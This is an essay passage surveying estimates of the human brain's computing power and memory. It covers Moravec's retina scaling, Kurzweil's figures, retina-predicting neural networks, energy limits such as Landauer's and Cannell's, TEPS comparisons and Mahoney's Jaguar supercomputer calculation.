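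The comparison also depends on how efficiently Deep Blue played chess. A program that played equally well with a tenth of the computation would change the ratio to 1/300, even though we would have learned nothing new about brains. The match is good evidence that 3 × 10¹² instructions per second are enough to play chess at Kasparov's level, but it doesn't support the figure of 10¹⁴ for everything else.

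### How Moravec's estimate changed

Moravec had been making such estimates for over two decades by then. According to his account in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he began in the early 1970s by comparing the number of switching operations in the brain with the number in computer circuits, and got about 10¹² operations per second. AI researchers' computers did about 10⁶ at the time, and he recalled that the researchers considered his figure horribly pessimistic.

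Moravec's 1976 essay, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, contains two calculations, one of which compares the human visual system with the PDP-10, a computer common in AI laboratories. Moravec assumed that the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, works as intensively as the retina and is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operation to an image. With a million fibres in the optic nerve and ten images per second, this gives 10¹⁰ simple operations per second, each on a single point of the image.

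A carefully hand-coded program on the PDP-10 took at least ten seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 by 256 points, so an image of a million points would have taken about 160 seconds. At that rate, the visual system was 1.6 million times as fast as the computer. Moravec reduced this estimate to 100,000 times, because a program wouldn't have to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

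The PDP-10 executed about a million instructions per second, so ten seconds for 65,536 points comes to about 150 instructions per point, close to the 100 instructions per detection that he used in 1998. If we count only one layer instead of a thousand, his 1976 numbers give 1.5 × 10⁹ instructions per second, which is also close to his later figure for the retina. His measurement of how much computation the program needs barely changed in 22 years, but his method of scaling it up to a whole brain did.

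The other calculation in the 1976 essay uses a different unit. Moravec wanted a measure of computing that would apply to any system, and he reasoned that things which compute a lot change state in complicated and unexpected ways. Information theory has a measure of unpredictability. If a system can move to any of N equally likely states, the move carries log₂ N bits, and dividing by the time it takes gives what Moravec called compute power, in bits per second. (When the states aren't equally likely, the number of bits is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them, where p is the probability of each, and it is always lower.)

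In one microsecond, the PDP-10 could execute one of 2⁵ instructions with one of 2⁴ accumulators (fast internal stores) and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That makes 2²⁷ possibilities, or 27 bits. After a correction for the many instruction sequences that lead to the same result, Moravec got about 8.5 × 10⁶ bits per second. For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each of which could either fire or not fire every millisecond:

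40 × 10⁹ bits × 1,000 changes per second = 4 × 10¹³ bits per second

This is a few million times the figure for the PDP-10, which he rounded to a million.

A neuron carries a full bit every millisecond only if it is equally likely to fire or stay silent in each one, which means an average of 500 spikes per second. The energy argument rules out that rate. A neuron that fires once per second is silent in 999 milliseconds out of 1,000, so its behaviour is very predictable, and it carries only 0.011 bits per millisecond by Moravec's own formula. If the neurons fire independently, the total for the brain falls to about 5 × 10¹¹ bits per second. At 0.1 spikes per second, it falls to 6 × 10¹⁰, only about 7,000 times the figure for the PDP-10.

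The formula measures how unpredictable the output is, so the result doesn't mean that a PDP-10 was within a factor of 7,000 of a brain. A neuron may have to combine thousands of inputs to produce a single spike, and a completely predictable machine has zero compute power by this measure, however much arithmetic it does. The 1976 figure of 4 × 10¹³ bits per second therefore isn't comparable to the 1998 figure of 10¹⁴ instructions per second, even though the numbers look similar.

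By the mid-1980s, Moravec had gone back to the retina and reached 10¹³ operations per second for the whole brain. He later recalled scaling by the number of neurons, but that can't fully explain the figure. The brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as the retina, which would raise the retina's 10⁹ operations per second to only 10¹². Reaching 10¹³ required a factor of 10,000, halfway (in orders of magnitude) between the ratio of neurons and his ratio of volumes. He may have been compromising between the two, since his 1988 book, which Carlsmith quotes, already described retinal neurons as smaller and more tightly packed than average. Leaving out the retina's light-sensitive cells would also bring the ratio of neurons closer to 10,000. In the 1990s he switched to volume alone, and the estimate rose to 10¹⁴.

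| Date | What Moravec compared | How he scaled it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 1970s | Switching in brains and circuits | not applicable | 10¹² operations per second |
| 1976 | Visual system and PDP-10 | × 1,000 layers, less a discount | 100,000 PDP-10s, for vision only |
| 1976 | Unpredictability of neurons and PDP-10 | not applicable | 4 × 10¹³ bits per second |
| Mid-1980s | Retina and robot vision | × 10,000 | 10¹³ operations per second |
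| 1998 | Retina and robot vision | × 100,000 | 10¹⁴ instructions per second |

Ralph Merkle's *Brain limits* also starts from the retina and allows about 100 steps for each ganglion cell's calculation, but it repeats the calculation 100 times per second instead of Moravec's ten, which gives 10¹⁰ steps per second for the retina. Merkle assumed that the brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and multiplied by that ratio to get between 10¹² and 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. His higher repetition rate and smaller scaling factor partly cancel, so his range includes Moravec's figures.

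### Kurzweil's two estimates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised these estimates in a 2005 book, scaling up from three parts of the brain. For the retina, he multiplied Moravec's figure by the ratio of the brain's weight to the retina's and got about 10¹⁴ calculations per second. For hearing, he relied on Lloyd Watts, who built programs that imitate parts of the auditory system. Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10¹¹ calculations per second. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Finally, Kurzweil used a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The simulation took 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron, which comes to 10¹⁵ for a brain of 10¹¹ neurons.

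Kurzweil took the rough agreement between the three estimates as a sign that the approach works, and raised the figure to 10¹⁶ to be safe. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the hearing regions contain more than 0.1 percent of the neurons, the second estimate is too high. The third may be too low, because most neurons in the cerebellum are small cells with few synapses, so simulating them may take unusually little computation.

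All three also share a bias toward easier brain functions, because researchers can only apply the method to regions whose work they have managed to program, and they tend to program the easy ones first. In 2005, detecting visual edges and locating sounds were among the few brain functions that a program could perform. If the harder functions also take more computation, scaling up from regions that computers can imitate will give too low a figure for the whole brain, and adding more such regions won't correct it.

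Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ is for a machine with the abilities of a human brain. He thought that copying a particular person's memory and personality might require simulating individual neurons and their parts, which he estimated would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (Rathi, 2022) derives this figure by multiplying 10¹⁶ synaptic transactions per second by 1,000 calculations per transaction, to account for the complicated ways dendrites combine signals.

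Kurzweil multiplied 10¹⁴ connections by the 200 times a second that each can act, once every five milliseconds, and rounded the result down from 2 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁶ transactions per second. That rate, like Bostrom's 100 signals per second, is far above the average that the brain's energy supply allows. At Carlsmith's rates of 0.1 to 1 signal per second, and with the same 1,000 calculations per signal, which is still a guess, the total is 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ calculations per second. Most of the apparent gap between the computation needed to do a brain's work and the computation needed to simulate its neurons then disappears.

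Kurzweil reaches a figure near 10¹⁶ in two different ways. In the book's functional estimate, he rounded up a total based on three brain regions. In Edge's interview *THE SINGULARITY*, he gave the brain's capacity as 20 million billion calculations per second, which is exactly what a hundred trillion connections produce at 200 calculations per second each. The similar figures don't show that the two methods agree, because one depends on how far he rounded up and the other on a firing rate that is too high.

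Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020. At the V100's 2020 price, $1,000 bought roughly 10¹³ FLOP/s, a thousand times less. Supercomputers did reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second, as Rathi noted from the speed of Fugaku. Kurzweil argued that errors in his estimate of the brain hardly mattered, because computers were improving so fast that being wrong by a factor of a thousand would delay his forecasts by only about eight years. An eight-year error may be acceptable in a forecast that covers a century, but it is large for a researcher deciding what to work on now.

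### What else the retina does

Moravec's program detects edges and motion. A page on Serendip Studio, a science education website, objects that he measured one of the retina's many tasks and treated the result as typical of all nerve tissue. Neuroscientists have since catalogued many of the others, including anticipating where a moving object will be, signaling that an expected flash hasn't come, adjusting to light levels that vary a billionfold over a day, and suppressing vision while the eye jumps.

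Some of these additions take little computation. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that a simple model with three variables can capture the retina's adaptation to light. But researchers who try to predict the spikes of ganglion cells have used much more computation than Moravec did, and Carlsmith calculated how much two of their neural networks use.

The first, by Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues in 2019, predicts how ganglion cells from a salamander respond to natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the recorded responses. A perfect score would be about 0.8, because the cells don't respond identically each time. The network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, mostly in its first layer, which processes the image. Adding cells takes little extra computation because it only enlarges the last layer. One of the network's designers, Stephen Baccus, could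 imagine extending it to 2,500 cells, which would reduce the computation to about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell. At that rate, a million ganglion cells would need about 10¹³ FLOP/s.

The second, by Eleanor Batty and colleagues in 2017, uses a network with internal memory to predict the responses of cells from a primate, and captures about 80 percent of the predictable variation. It takes about 10⁵ FLOPs for every 0.83 milliseconds, or about 10⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith wasn't sure how many cells the network could cover, so he assigned all of its computation to one cell, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole retina.

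These totals are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's 10⁹, but they depend heavily on how many cells share a network. A typical experiment records five to fifteen cells, and if the salamander network served only ten, the retina would need 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s instead of 10¹³. If the primate network could serve 1,000 cells with little extra computation, its total would fall to around 10¹¹.

The networks don't reproduce everything the retina does either. Researchers trained them on a narrow range of black-and-white images, no more than 50 points across, and they don't adapt to changing light. A complete model might therefore need more computation. Carlsmith still suspected that the networks use far more computation than the retina's job requires, and his reason seems convincing. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, takes colour images of 224 by 224 points and needs only about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s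 to process ten of them per second. That is half the computation the salamander network uses, for an image with about 20 times as many points. EfficientNet-B2 also identifies the objects in the image, which the retina can't do, and it presumably has to find edges to do so.

The two kinds of program also have different goals. Moravec wanted to extract the same information about a scene as the retina does, while the networks predict when particular cells fire. A robot needs the information but not the exact spikes. Barak Pearlmutter, whom Carlsmith also consulted, expected Moravec's estimates of the computation needed for robot vision to be accurate, and Carlsmith found it somewhat surprising that the tasks Moravec left out should raise those estimates by a factor of 10,000 or more. If they don't, most of the difference must come from predicting spikes or from inefficient networks.

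### From the retina to the rest of the brain

The choice of how to scale up adds further uncertainty. Carlsmith tried several ratios with all three estimates for the retina.

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | From Moravec's 10⁹ | From the salamander network's 10¹³ | From the primate network's 10¹⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
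| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |

Estimates differ even on the retina's weight. Moravec used 0.02 grams, while Rahul Sarpeshkar's dimensions imply 0.4 grams, which would cut Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ to about 4 × 10¹². Part of the difference may come from which parts of the retina each counted. In Kurzweil's version of the argument, only a fifth of the retina's depth processes the image, and the rest captures it.

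Anders Sandberg objected to scaling by volume because the retina and the brain have different kinds of tissue, and he preferred to scale by neuron count. Moravec replied that evolution can build two small neurons with the same materials and energy as one large one, and that the amount of tissue is therefore a better guide than the number of cells. The cerebellum has about 80 percent of the brain's neurons but only about 10 percent of its mass, so scaling up from it by mass would give an estimate about eight times higher than scaling up by neuron count.

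Synapses may be the best basis for scaling up, since they account for most of the computation in the signal-counting estimates. Sarpeshkar lists about a billion synapses in the retina, or ten per neuron, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron in the rest of the brain. On that count, Moravec's program would use one instruction per synapse per second. The middle of Carlsmith's signal-counting range works out at about three FLOPs per synapse per second. It is mildly encouraging that these figures are close, since one comes from robot vision and the other from physiology. But the comparison depends on Sarpeshkar's count of retinal synapses, and Carlsmith didn't know where that count came from.

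Scaling up by size does not correct for differences between the retina's work and that of the rest of the brain. The retina does one fixed set of tasks and probably changes less with experience than most of the brain, so a program that imitates it includes little or no computation for learning. Signals in the retina mostly travel in one direction, while circuits in the cortex have many loops. The retina also has to fit inside the eye and let light through. Moravec argued, however, that vision is so important to survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. Several retina specialists were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from it. Meister told Carlsmith that the retina is not particularly simple compared with other circuits, since it probably has a hundred types of cell.

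### Programs that recognise images

Since about 2012, researchers have also been able to compare neural networks with the visual cortex. This region is a better sample of the brain than the retina because it is part of the cortex and learns from experience. Image-recognition networks sort photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. In one test that allowed five labels per picture, a person included the right label 94.9 percent of the time, and GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, did so 93.2 percent of the time.

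There is some evidence that these networks work a little like the visual cortex. In 2019, Santiago Cadena and colleagues used the internal activity of an image-recognition network to predict the spikes of neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Their predictions accounted for 51.6 percent of the variation that a model could in principle explain. A network they trained directly on the recordings did no better, at 49.8 percent. These were the best results at the time, but both networks left about half of that variation unexplained.

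Scaling up from a vision network to the whole brain requires knowing what share of the visual cortex's work the network does, and nobody has measured this. Moravec's essay *Ripples and Puddles* puts the visual cortex at ten billion neurons, about a tenth of the brain's total. If EfficientNet-B2 did all of the visual cortex's work with 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, the whole brain would need only 10¹¹ FLOP/s. That is surely too low, because besides naming objects, people use the visual cortex to judge depth, follow moving objects and guide their hands. If naming objects is 1 percent of the work, the estimate for the brain rises to 10¹³ FLOP/s, and if it is 0.01 percent, to 10¹⁵.

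The calculation is more useful in reverse. If the brain needed more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, naming objects would have to be less than a millionth of what the visual cortex does. That is hard to believe of an ability people use all day, although a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories does much less than people do when they recognise things. Carlsmith treated the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s isn't much too low. He treated the neural networks that predict retinal spikes, which point to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, as even weaker evidence that the range is much too low.

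## Limits set by energy and communication

The estimates so far depend on judgements about which parts of the brain's activity matter. Another approach is to calculate how much computation the brain's energy supply could support. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum energy for certain steps of a computation, which limits how many of those steps the brain can perform each second.

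### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat a computer must give off when it erases a bit. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and the machine resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one. The entropy of a system is k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements it could be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, so halving W lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, which means that the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell loses. At temperature T, that takes kT ln 2 joules of heat. The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin, which gives:

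1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit

20 watts ÷ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erased bits per second

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, got 1.6 × 10²² because he used an energy per bit less than half the correct value. Both figures are generous because they are calculated as if all 20 watts went to erasing bits. Carlsmith cites a rough estimate that 40 percent of the brain's energy goes to housekeeping such as making proteins.

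A limit on how many bits the brain can erase per second limits its FLOP/s only if anything it does that is worth one FLOP erases at least one bit. Ordinary FLOPs easily meet this condition. If a computer adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the answer, nobody can tell from 81 which numbers went in. An 8-bit FLOP takes in two 8-bit numbers and leaves one, so it erases at least eight bits, and the intermediate steps in a real circuit erase many more. The table shows how much the limit depends on the energy an operation is assumed to use. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP, which supplies most of the energy in cells, to do a FLOP's worth of work.

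| Assumed cost of one operation | Operations per second on 20 watts |
| --- | --- |
| One erased bit | 7 × 10²¹ |
| 8 erased bits (the least for an ordinary 8-bit FLOP) | 9 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 molecules of ATP | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 512 erased bits (8-bit multiplication in an efficient digital circuit) | 10¹⁹ |

Meta's Prometheus, with its peak of 1.5 × 10²¹, is already faster than every limit in the table except the first.

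### Whether the brain has to erase bits

A computation can avoid Landauer's limit if its inputs can always be worked out from its outputs. A machine that adds 58 and 23 and keeps the 23 alongside the sum, 81, can recover the 58, so it has erased nothing. Some hard problems also have this property. Finding the two prime factors of a large number may take an enormous number of FLOPs, but multiplying the factors gives back the original number, so in principle the whole task requires no erasure. The number of FLOPs in a computation therefore doesn't determine how many bits it must erase.

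In theory, a programmer can make any computation reversible by using extra memory or time, but opinions differ on how much is needed. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) cites early results in which making a computation reversible squares the memory it needs or increases its running time exponentially, though these results hold only in particular models of computation. The physicist Jess Riedel told Carlsmith that the overhead is modest for large computations.

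Building the hardware is much harder. A reversible computer saves energy only if its parts also produce almost no waste heat, and the brain's parts produce a lot. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) puts the energy of one spike at 23 trillionths of a joule, enough to erase nearly eight billion bits at Landauer's limit. Signals also cross synapses by diffusion, which inherently increases entropy. But cells assemble proteins using only about ten times the theoretical minimum energy, so biology can come close to the limit. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, thought some of the brain's processes might be nearly reversible too.

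Even if the brain erases many bits, each erasure might do more than one FLOP's worth of computation. Two electric currents flowing into the same wire add together without further circuitry. An analogue circuit can multiply two 8-bit numbers with four to eight transistors, while a digital one needs about 3,000. If the brain computes in similar ways, a digital computer might need many FLOPs to reproduce one low-energy physical event.

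Carlsmith still considered it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. He was persuaded mostly by how much heat the brain's machinery wastes, and he noted that this argument hardly uses Landauer's limit. That seems right, and it makes the exact figure of 7 × 10²¹ less important than it looks. If a spike uses billions of times the minimum energy, the brain is probably doing far less computation than the limit allows. David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, expected the limit to give a substantial overestimate for this reason. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he also warned that Landauer's original formula covers only a simple case.

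The limit also applies only to programs that do roughly what the brain does. Researchers might first find a program that works differently and wastes far more computation. The brain's energy supply doesn't limit what such a program would need, which could be 10²³ FLOP/s.

### What a nerve signal costs

Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, used the energy that nerve signals actually take. Many axons have a fatty sheath called myelin, with a gap about every millimetre, and a spike jumps from gap to gap. At each jump the membrane discharges and recharges like a capacitor. From its capacitance C and the voltage V, Merkle calculated the energy of one jump:

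½CV² = ½ × 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads × (0.11 volts)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules

He allowed 10 watts for useful work, enough for 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second. He converted jumps into synapse operations using image recognition, which a person can do in about a tenth of a second. A synapse takes about a millisecond to respond, so in a tenth of a second a signal can pass through at most 100 synapses while travelling roughly 100 millimetres. At one synapse per millimetre, the brain performs at most 2 × 10¹⁵ synapse operations per second. This is over three million times lower than the figure from Landauer's limit, and only slightly above the 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second implied by Carlsmith's synapse counts and firing rates.

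The conversion is the weak step because Merkle followed one signal along one path, whereas axons branch and form synapses all along their branches. The brain has roughly 10⁹ metres of axons and dendrites and at least 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 or more per millimetre. At that density, the same energy would support 2 × 10¹⁷ synapse operations per second. The real limit is probably lower, because the thin branches where most synapses sit have no myelin and use more energy per millimetre. It is still much tighter than Landauer's, provided that one synapse operation is equivalent to only a few FLOPs.

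Merkle's calculation assumes that the brain uses its energy to send signals, and later work supports this. In 2021 William Levy and Victoria Calvert divided the energy used by the human cortex between computation, meaning what a neuron does with the signals it receives, and communication, mainly sending spikes. They found that communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation. Even if the brain's full 20 watts were available and divided in the same ratio, computation would get only 0.56 watts, enough to erase 2 × 10²⁰ bits per second.

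They also found that a neuron uses about 10⁸ times more energy per bit than the physical minimum. Combining the two results gives less than 2 × 10¹² bits per second for the whole brain. Like Moravec's 1976 measure, this figure is for bits of output, not operations.

### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Others have concluded that the brain is close to the physical limit. According to *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), the brain's computing and communication use only 1.26 times the minimum energy. The calculation assumes that the brain performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and erases 128 bits for each FLOP. This would take at least 2.37 watts, compared with the roughly 3 watts actually used. If we assume 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and eight bits instead, the brain uses over 100,000 times the minimum. Sandberg complained that starting from an assumed number of operations "will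 give you any answer you want."

Jake Cannell made a more careful argument in a 2022 essay. He pointed out that Landauer's limit is too low for practical computing, because a switch that uses only kT ln 2 is either infinitely slow or wrong half the time. The chance of an error falls exponentially as the energy rises, and he put the energy for a reliable switch at about 10⁻¹⁹ joules. He then treated a wire as a row of switches one nanometre long, each of which uses that much energy whenever a bit passes. With 10¹⁸ nanometres of wiring in the brain, carrying an average of 10 bits per second, the minimum is:

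10¹⁸ nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10⁻¹⁹ joules = 1 watt

Cannell assumed that each synaptic signal requires something like a multiplication with 8-bit precision. An analogue device needs about 100,000 charged particles to be that precise, which takes around 10⁻¹⁵ joules. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ signals per second, this adds 0.1 to 1 watt. He concluded that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size, and that it can't be performing much more than 10¹⁵ operations per second.

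The brain's efficiency affects how much chips could still improve after AGI. If the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it. But if Cannell is right, ordinary chips will match it only when they have little improvement left.

The essay was controversial, and *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* offered money for examining its claims, including those about energy limits and losses in wires. The model of wires is the most doubtful part. Merkle's 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per millimetre is less than twice Landauer's limit if a signal must use the minimum energy for one bit at every nanometre, but more than a million times the limit if it must use that energy only once per millimetre. Several readers saw no physical reason for a wire to use that energy at every nanometre. Cannell replied that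 the usual formula for charging a wire gives almost the same energy as his model, which he thought could hardly be a coincidence.

One reader offered an ordinary network cable as a counterexample to Cannell's figure for reliable signals. The cable carries 10 billion bits per second in each direction over 100 metres, using 2 to 5 watts at each end. This is 2 to 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre, 20 to 50 times less than Cannell's figure. So his figure can't be a minimum for wires in general, although it may be realistic for the very thin ones in chips and brains.

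The synapse calculation is sensitive to precision because the number of particles required quadruples with each extra bit. Cannell himself cites measurements of about five bits for synapses in the hippocampus. Using five bits instead of eight would reduce the minimum power 64-fold, to between about 0.002 and 0.02 watts.

Even if the brain ran its circuits with perfect efficiency, a different design might think more efficiently. Neurons are so slow that the brain can take only a dozen to a hundred sequential steps in the time it needs to recognise something. Evolution therefore couldn't use a method that needs thousands of sequential steps, however little computation it took overall. One of Cannell's readers compared this to a chip calculating a sine, which needs a huge table of stored answers if it must finish within two clock cycles but almost no memory if it has 200.

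Energy efficiency is also less important to AI developers than it was to evolution. Cannell estimated that a brain-sized network on GPUs, the chips used for most AI work, would use about a kilowatt per copy, a hundred times as much as a brain. The electricity would cost roughly $2,000 a year, far less than a person's salary.

### Counting messages instead of operations

Computers, like brains, spend much of their energy on moving information. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts the energy for one 16-bit FLOP at about 150 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules each) and for reading one bit from main memory at about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses around 500 times as much energy as a 16-bit FLOP. For adding two 32-bit numbers, *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites a ratio of about 64,000.

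At 5,000 femtojoules per bit, a computer would use 5,000 joules to read 10¹⁵ bits, which is about enough to store the brain's synaptic weights. Reading them all a hundred times a second would take 500 kilowatts. A program that reads a weight only when a signal arrives would need 0.5 to 5 kilowatts at Carlsmith's firing rates, so skipping idle synapses saves even more energy on memory traffic than on arithmetic.

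Supercomputer designers measure this kind of performance in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. The test uses a graph, which is a set of points connected by links (edges). The computer starts at one point, visits all the points linked to it, then all the points linked to those, and so on. Its score is the number of links it follows per second. The test requires only trivial arithmetic, but following the links means fetching data from all over the memory.

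AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* applies this measure to the brain by treating neurons as points, synapses as links, and each signal at a synapse as one traversal:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

In November 2014 the supercomputer Sequoia held the record at 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, which is within the brain's estimated range. AI Impacts estimated that matching the brain would cost $4,700 to $170,000 per hour and expected the cost to fall below $100 per hour within seven to fourteen years.

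Estimating in TEPS avoids having to decide how many operations a signal is worth, a choice that accounts for a factor of 100 in Carlsmith's range. But the estimate is only partly independent of the operation counts, because both use the same synapse numbers and firing rates, and errors in those would affect both. The TEPS estimate also leaves out communication inside neurons.

The test may also be harder than what the brain does, because its graphs are random and a link can lead anywhere, whereas many of the brain's connections are short. On the other hand, each point in the test has an average of 32 links, compared with several thousand for a neuron. AI Impacts expected this to make little difference, since the time taken depends mainly on the total number of links followed.

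To convert TEPS to FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight top supercomputers and found that they had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. If brains had the same ratio, they would perform between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This is weak evidence because the ratio takes the place of the number of operations per signal, and it reflects how engineers chose to balance their machines at the time.

Comparing the brain with chips on other features gives quite different results. Carlsmith reports a rough estimate by Christiano that the brain moves about 10¹¹ bytes per second between nearby neurons, while a V100 chip can read 10¹² bytes per second from its memory. If the brain's computing speed is in proportion to the data it moves, it is at most the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. But holding the brain's synaptic weights would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together would provide 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

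### The Jaguar supercomputer

In November 2009, on a mailing list about future technology, the data-compression specialist Matt Mahoney considered running a network of 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on the Jaguar supercomputer, updating every synapse 10 to 100 times per second. His calculation appears in a reply by another member, Luke (2009), in *The Jaguar Supercomputer*. Jaguar had 37,376 processors with six cores each, 299 terabytes of memory and a peak speed of 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

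A table with an entry for every pair of neurons would need 10²² bytes, far more than Jaguar could store, so Mahoney considered a list of only the existing connections. To follow them, the program would have to jump around in memory, taking about 50 nanoseconds per jump. For 10¹⁵ synapses, that comes to 5 × 10⁷ seconds, which he rounded up to 10⁸. An update that should take a tenth of a second would take about three years, making the simulation 10⁹ times slower than real time.

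Mahoney's solution was to divide the network by location. He imagined a million processors, each simulating one cubic millimetre of brain with 10⁵ neurons and 10⁹ synapses. Because neurons mostly connect to their neighbours, each processor could store its cube's connections as a complete table of 10⁵ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁰ entries and read it sequentially. Each would need 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per second. The processors would exchange very little data, since only about a million axons would cross the boundary of a cube, each carrying 10 to 100 bits per second. He concluded that "a million off the shelf processors or a few hundred Jaguars" could simulate a human brain.

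Those two answers are inconsistent, since a million processors would make only 27 Jaguars. Each Jaguar processor ran at about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, less than his cubes require. Dividing the total, 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, by Jaguar's speed gives 43 to 430 machines, so "a few hundred" is the better answer.

A bigger problem with the figure of 10⁹ is that it assumes the whole machine makes one memory access at a time. If all 37,376 processors fetched data at once, an update would take about 1,300 seconds, which is 13,000 to 130,000 times too long. Mahoney's list of connections also needs 4,000 terabytes, 13 times Jaguar's memory, so most of it would have to stay on disk, where each access takes far longer. Jaguar's arithmetic was also too slow. At two FLOPs per synapse, the updates require 2 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is 9 to 90 times Jaguar's peak.

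Mahoney gave Jaguar's total memory bandwidth as 478 gigabytes per second, but he must have meant terabytes, because memory of the type he lists supplies about 12.8 gigabytes per second to each processor. At one byte per entry, a cube's table takes up 10 gigabytes, and reading it 10 to 100 times per second requires 100 to 1,000 gigabytes per second. Each cube would therefore need 8 to 80 of Jaguar's processors, and the whole brain would need 200 to 2,000 Jaguars. Even with the better layout, memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic.

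With these corrections, dividing the network by location makes it run about 60 times faster on the same hardware. Most of the apparent improvement from 10⁹ to a few hundred came from running the processors in parallel, which Jaguar could have done with either layout.

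## How many bits a human mind stores

Memory limited Mahoney's plan for Jaguar more than arithmetic did. But his figure of 10¹⁵ synapses describes the brain's hardware, and a machine may not need memory for every one of them to match a person.

People use "the brain's memory" for four different quantities. The first is the physical capacity of the synapses, which depends on how many there are and how many different strengths each can take. The second is the information a person retains from experience, which may be far smaller than that capacity. The third is the information in the genome, which people are born with. The fourth is the working memory a machine needs to hold the intermediate results of its computation.

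The human genome is the easiest to measure. It has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. Moravec thought that the few hundred million bits in an insect's genome were enough to specify every connection of its hundred thousand neurons. Humans have a million times as many neurons, but their genome holds only about ten times as many bits. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10¹⁴ connections would take almost 4 × 10¹⁵ bits, over half a million times what the genome holds. Genes can therefore provide only general rules for the wiring, and experience and chance must determine the rest.

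Working memory is harder to measure because psychologists and programmers mean different things by it. Psychologists mean what a person can keep in mind at once, which George Miller put at about seven items. An item may be a digit or a whole phrase, so this doesn't translate into a number of bits. The online essay *One Minute Every Moment* suggests a minimum of 2,016 bits, because the memory athlete Andrea Muzii memorised a 630-digit number within five minutes. Someone who studies a number for that long is surely using long-term memory as well, so his feat is better evidence of how fast people can learn, which in his case was about seven bits per second. A program that simulates neurons needs working memory to hold the current state of each one. At one byte per neuron, that is 86 gigabytes, regardless of how much the simulated person knows.

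### Estimates from the hardware

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. He reported estimates of the brain's storage from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, favoured the lower values, and suspected that most of it held visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if the game required more than 10⁹ bits, at least against a blind opponent, and thought a store of 10⁷ bits was practical with existing technology.

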